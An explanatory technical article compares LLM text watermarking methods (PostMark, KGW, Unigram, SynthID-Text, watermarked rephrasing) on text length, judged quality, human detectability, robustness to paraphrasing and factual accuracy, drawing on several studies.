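PostMark makes a text much longer and adds statements that the original model never wrote. In the 2024 tests, a language-model judge usually rated the marked text at least as good as the unmarked text. In a later independent test that compared marked texts with their originals, PostMark scored lower than every logit watermark tested. Logit watermarks also harm the text, but the amount depends on the method. KGW noticeably lowers quality and accuracy at high strength, while SynthID-Text lowers them much less.

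### What the Inserter changes

Some insertions hardly matter. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a sentence about prison terms of three to ten years gains the words "of imprisonment". Others add content. A text about Mount Elbert praises the mountain's ability to sustain life, and the marked version continues "almost as if it wears an armor of resilience". In a text about a commander named Headlam, the Inserter adds the sentence "His attention to detail was evident in every aspect of the unit's operations." The original passage mentions discipline and teamwork but not attention to detail.

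These additions lengthened GPT-4's texts from 301 to 507 tokens on average, or 68%. Across the four models, the increase ranged from 59% to 75%. At r = 12%, a 301-token text of roughly 230 words must include about 27 new words, so each new word adds seven or eight tokens, even though the prompt asks for brevity.

Yang and colleagues' synonym method added only about five tokens per text. Logit watermarks usually changed the length by less than a quarter. The exception was KGW on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which raised the average from 315 to 588 tokens, a larger increase than PostMark's.

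### Which continuation does a judge prefer?

Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo 100 openings from Wikipedia, each with an unwatermarked and a watermarked continuation. They asked it to pick the better continuation or call a tie, based on relevance to the opening, coherence and how interesting the text was. The soft win rate is the percentage of pairs in which it picked the watermarked text or called a tie.

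| Model | PostMark@12 | KGW | Unigram | Synonym method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74 | 37 | 17 | 45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68 | 52 | 52 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64 | 57 | 54 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | not possible | not possible | 53 |

With 100 pairs, each figure could be off by nine or ten points, so the difference between PostMark and KGW on Mistral could easily be due to chance. The differences on the two Llama models probably aren't.

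Unigram's 17 is on Llama-3-8B, where it survived paraphrasing much better than PostMark. Its texts often repeated the same words, such as "Mount of Snow is peak of Mount" in one case. This may be partly because δ was set high, at 4. A lower δ would probably have produced better text with a watermark that was easier to remove.

The soft win rate includes ties, so a rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge preferred the watermarked text more often than the unmarked text. PostMark's 64 on GPT-4 means that the judge preferred the unmarked text in 36 pairs. PostMark could have finished anywhere from 36 pairs behind, if the other 64 were all ties, to 28 ahead, if they were all wins. The paper doesn't say how many were ties.

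Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) ran a stricter test in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, but did not include PostMark. GPT-4o-mini judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Each continuation was about 200 tokens, so length should have had little influence. Per 100 pairs, KGW lost about 11 more than it won, while SynthID-Text won as many as it lost. SynthID-Text also survived paraphrasing more often than KGW, so its better quality did not come from a weaker watermark.

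### Did length or the choice of judge help PostMark?

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges can favour longer texts. They told GPT-4-Turbo to ignore length, but length may still have affected its judgments. KGW's best soft win rate was on Mistral, the only model whose texts it made much longer. That fits a length bias, although three models are too few to establish one.

The judge and the Inserter, GPT-4o, also both came from OpenAI, and judges can be biased towards text from similar models. GPT-4o may also write better than the small models whose texts it edited. PostMark scored highest on Llama-3-8B, the only one of the four models without instruction tuning and so probably the one whose text editing could improve most.

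The paper reports no control in which GPT-4o rewrites the texts without a word list. If those rewrites also won or tied in about 70% of pairs, the judge would be rewarding GPT-4o's editing, and the inserted words might still harm the text.

### More words, worse text

The same judge compared six insertion ratios. The detection rates are for paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate.

| Insertion ratio | Soft win rate | Detected after paraphrasing (%) |
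|---|---|---|
| 6% | 84 | 20.8 |
| 8% | 79 | 28.2 |
| 12% | 64 | 59.4 |
| 15% | 67 | 61.9 |
| 20% | 62 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 55 | 98.0 |

A watermark can survive a paraphrase nearly always, but this requires adding about 69 words to a 230-word text. The table also suggests that the judge's bias toward longer texts has limits, because higher ratios should produce longer texts, yet the judge favored them less.

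After paraphrasing, KGW's detection rate on instruction-tuned models was between 16% and 24%, and PostMark's at r = 6% was about the same. KGW's soft win rates on those models were 52 and 57, while PostMark's was 84. The comparison is rough because the PostMark figures are for GPT-4's texts, but it suggests that PostMark's advantage with this judge doesn't depend on being less robust.

The differences between neighbouring rows are mostly too small to guide a choice. For example, the judge preferred 15% to 12%, but the extra words can't really have made the text better.

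### What human readers noticed

Chang and colleagues also hired two annotators, who each compared 20 pairs of GPT-4 texts per setting. At both r = 12% and r = 6%, the annotators preferred the marked text or called a tie more than half the time, overall and on each of the three criteria. Texts marked at 6% did better, especially on coherence. But the human soft win rates were much lower than GPT-4-Turbo's, which is another reason to suspect that GPT-4-Turbo rated PostMark's texts too highly. With 40 verdicts per setting, the margin of error is about 15 points.

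For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study in which people preferred KGW's text to unmarked text 38.4% of the time. That figure counts only preferences, while PostMark's also counts ties, so comparing the two doesn't show that readers like PostMark better.

In a second study, the annotators tried to find the inserted words by highlighting any that seemed out of place in 20 marked and 20 unmarked texts of similar length. Slightly under half of the highlighted words were real insertions (precision 0.46), and the annotators missed 97% of the insertions (recall 0.03). Deleting every word they highlighted would therefore barely weaken the watermark.

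The annotators did highlight more words in marked texts (3.45 on average) than in unmarked ones (2.2), so the marked texts may have read slightly oddly even though the readers couldn't tell why. We can also learn little from the study about an attacker who has many marked texts to compare, or who asks a language model to look for padding.

### An independent test

In their April 2025 spoofing study, Li An, Yujian Liu and colleagues watermarked 200 existing news articles and 200 existing written answers to questions. PostMark inserted words at r = 6%. For KGW and Unigram, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rephrased the texts while applying the watermark at δ = 3. The researchers chose these strengths to give all methods a similar perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A language model then compared each watermarked text with its original and rated its quality and relevance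 as 1 (poor), 2 (fair) or 3 (good).

| Method | ROC-AUC after paraphrasing, news (%) | ROC-AUC after paraphrasing, answers (%) | Text quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostMark | 89.0 | 87.2 | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| KGW | 72.7 | 78.0 | 2.83 | 2.41 |
| Unigram | 82.0 | 86.1 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| Liu and colleagues' own | 72.0 | 81.0 | 2.82 | 2.38 |

PostMark was the hardest to remove and did the most damage. Its lead over Unigram on the answers was only one point, but when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did the rephrasing, Unigram fell to 62.5% and KGW to 67.4%. PostMark's figures didn't change because it doesn't use the rephrasing model.

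The attempt to equalise quality evidently failed, because the judge's assessments still showed a large gap even though all the methods had similar perplexities. Language models assign fairly high probability to fluent padding, so it can lower the quality of a text without raising its perplexity much.

KGW was no better than PostMark at revealing that a text's meaning had been changed. After the sentiment reversals, its ROC-AUC was about 99%, slightly higher than PostMark's. Most of KGW's green tokens were still in place, as were most of PostMark's inserted words. The researchers' own method is designed to lose the watermark when the meaning changes, and its ROC-AUC fell to between 29% and 35%. But on the news articles, its watermark survived paraphrasing that kept the meaning no better than KGW's did.

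### Why the two judges disagree

The independent test used r = 6%, the same ratio at which GPT-4-Turbo had given PostMark a soft win rate of 84%, so a heavier watermark can't explain the difference.

The judges had different tasks. GPT-4-Turbo was given the opening of an article and two continuations, with no reason to treat either as the correct version. The sentence about Headlam's attention to detail is relevant and coherent, and it might even make the passage more interesting. The judge in the independent test was given the original and had to assess how well the new version preserved its meaning and key information, so in that test the same sentence is an unsupported addition.

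This explains the relevance score better than the quality score, which covers fluency, grammar and consistency. Liu and colleagues blame words that don't fit the context. The set-up may also have favoured the other methods. Their rephrasing prompt asked for preserved meaning, good grammar and a similar length, which is close to what the judge assessed, while PostMark's Inserter had to work in every word on a list. KGW was also used here at a lower strength and only to paraphrase good human writing, whereas in 2024 it was applied to small models as they wrote their own text.

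The low relevance score also casts doubt on one of the original paper's checks, in which Chang and colleagues treat the high similarity between the embeddings of original and marked texts as evidence that PostMark preserves the general meaning. An embedding that hardly changes when someone reverses a text's sentiment won't reveal a few invented details.

### Rephrasing as the alternative

Outsiders who want a logit watermark can use watermarked rephrasing, which Fernandez and colleagues at Meta tested in detail in December 2025. It worked well on books and Wikipedia articles. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rephrased a passage from *A Christmas Carol* using the same kind of watermark as EXP. The text grew by only 7%, and about one in 60,000 unmarked texts would match its watermark score by chance.

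Rephrasing causes its own harm, though. Scrooge's joke that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost became "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun, and the crumb of cheese disappeared from his list of foods. The similarity score was still 0.90, which illustrates a limitation the researchers acknowledge in relying on automated quality measures.

Larger rephrasing models kept the meaning better but left weaker watermarks because their entropy is lower. When the model rewrote texts of 4,000 tokens in one go, they shrank to 70% of their length. Rewriting in chunks of 500 tokens kept 86% of the length and made the watermark much easier to detect.

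Results were weakest on code. At a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, 71% of the programs rewritten by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still passed their tests, and the detector caught 29% of those at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With the 70B model, 90% still passed, but the detector caught almost none. Chang and colleagues did not test PostMark on code, which has little room for extra words outside comments and names.

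On prose, rephrasing can now also survive paraphrasing better than PostMark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to choose the green list for each text. With Llama as the rephraser, the ROC-AUC after paraphrasing was 95% on news and 100% on answers, compared with 89% and 87% for PostMark. The PostMark figures are the ones from April, so this is not a second independent test of it. The small model must be retrained for each rephrasing model, and the researchers measured text quality only by perplexity, which had failed to show PostMark's problems.

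### Factual errors

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a biography into individual claims and gives the percentage that Wikipedia supports. On 100 biographies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 40.2 without a watermark. The score fell to 37.8 with KGW, 37.2 with Unigram, 37.3 with PostMark@12 and 38.3 with PostMark at r = 6%. The differences between the watermarks are too small to rank them.

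However, these scores are percentages, so they don't show how many unsupported claims PostMark adds. Suppose an unwatermarked biography has 40 claims, 24 of them unsupported. With KGW, it might still have 40 claims, and a score of 37.8 would mean about 25 were unsupported. If PostMark's insertions raised the total to 60, a score of 37.3 would mean about 38 were unsupported. The paper doesn't give the number of claims, so the real increase may be smaller, especially if much of the new text is too vague to check.

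Logit watermarks can also make a model misstate facts it has just been given. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. Stronger watermarks reduced accuracy much more. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with KGW, accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the watermark was strong enough for the detector to catch 50% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, by 12.9 points at 90%, and by 22.3 points at 98%. A watermark like SynthID-Text lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points at the 90% detection level.

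Part of the damage is direct, since the watermark may favour "May 21" when the supplied passage gives "May 12". The rest builds up as the model continues from words the watermark has influenced and gives less and less weight to the passage.

PostMark can't cause errors in this way because the text is complete before PostMark starts editing, though GPT-4o may still make mistakes during the edit. Watermarked rephrasing probably can cause them, since the rephraser also works from a text that contains the correct facts. Ye and colleagues reduced KGW's loss at the 90% level from 12.9 points to 0.9 by exempting names, dates and numbers from the watermark and increasing the model's attention to the facts in the passage. Anyone who runs their own rephrasing model could try the same changes.
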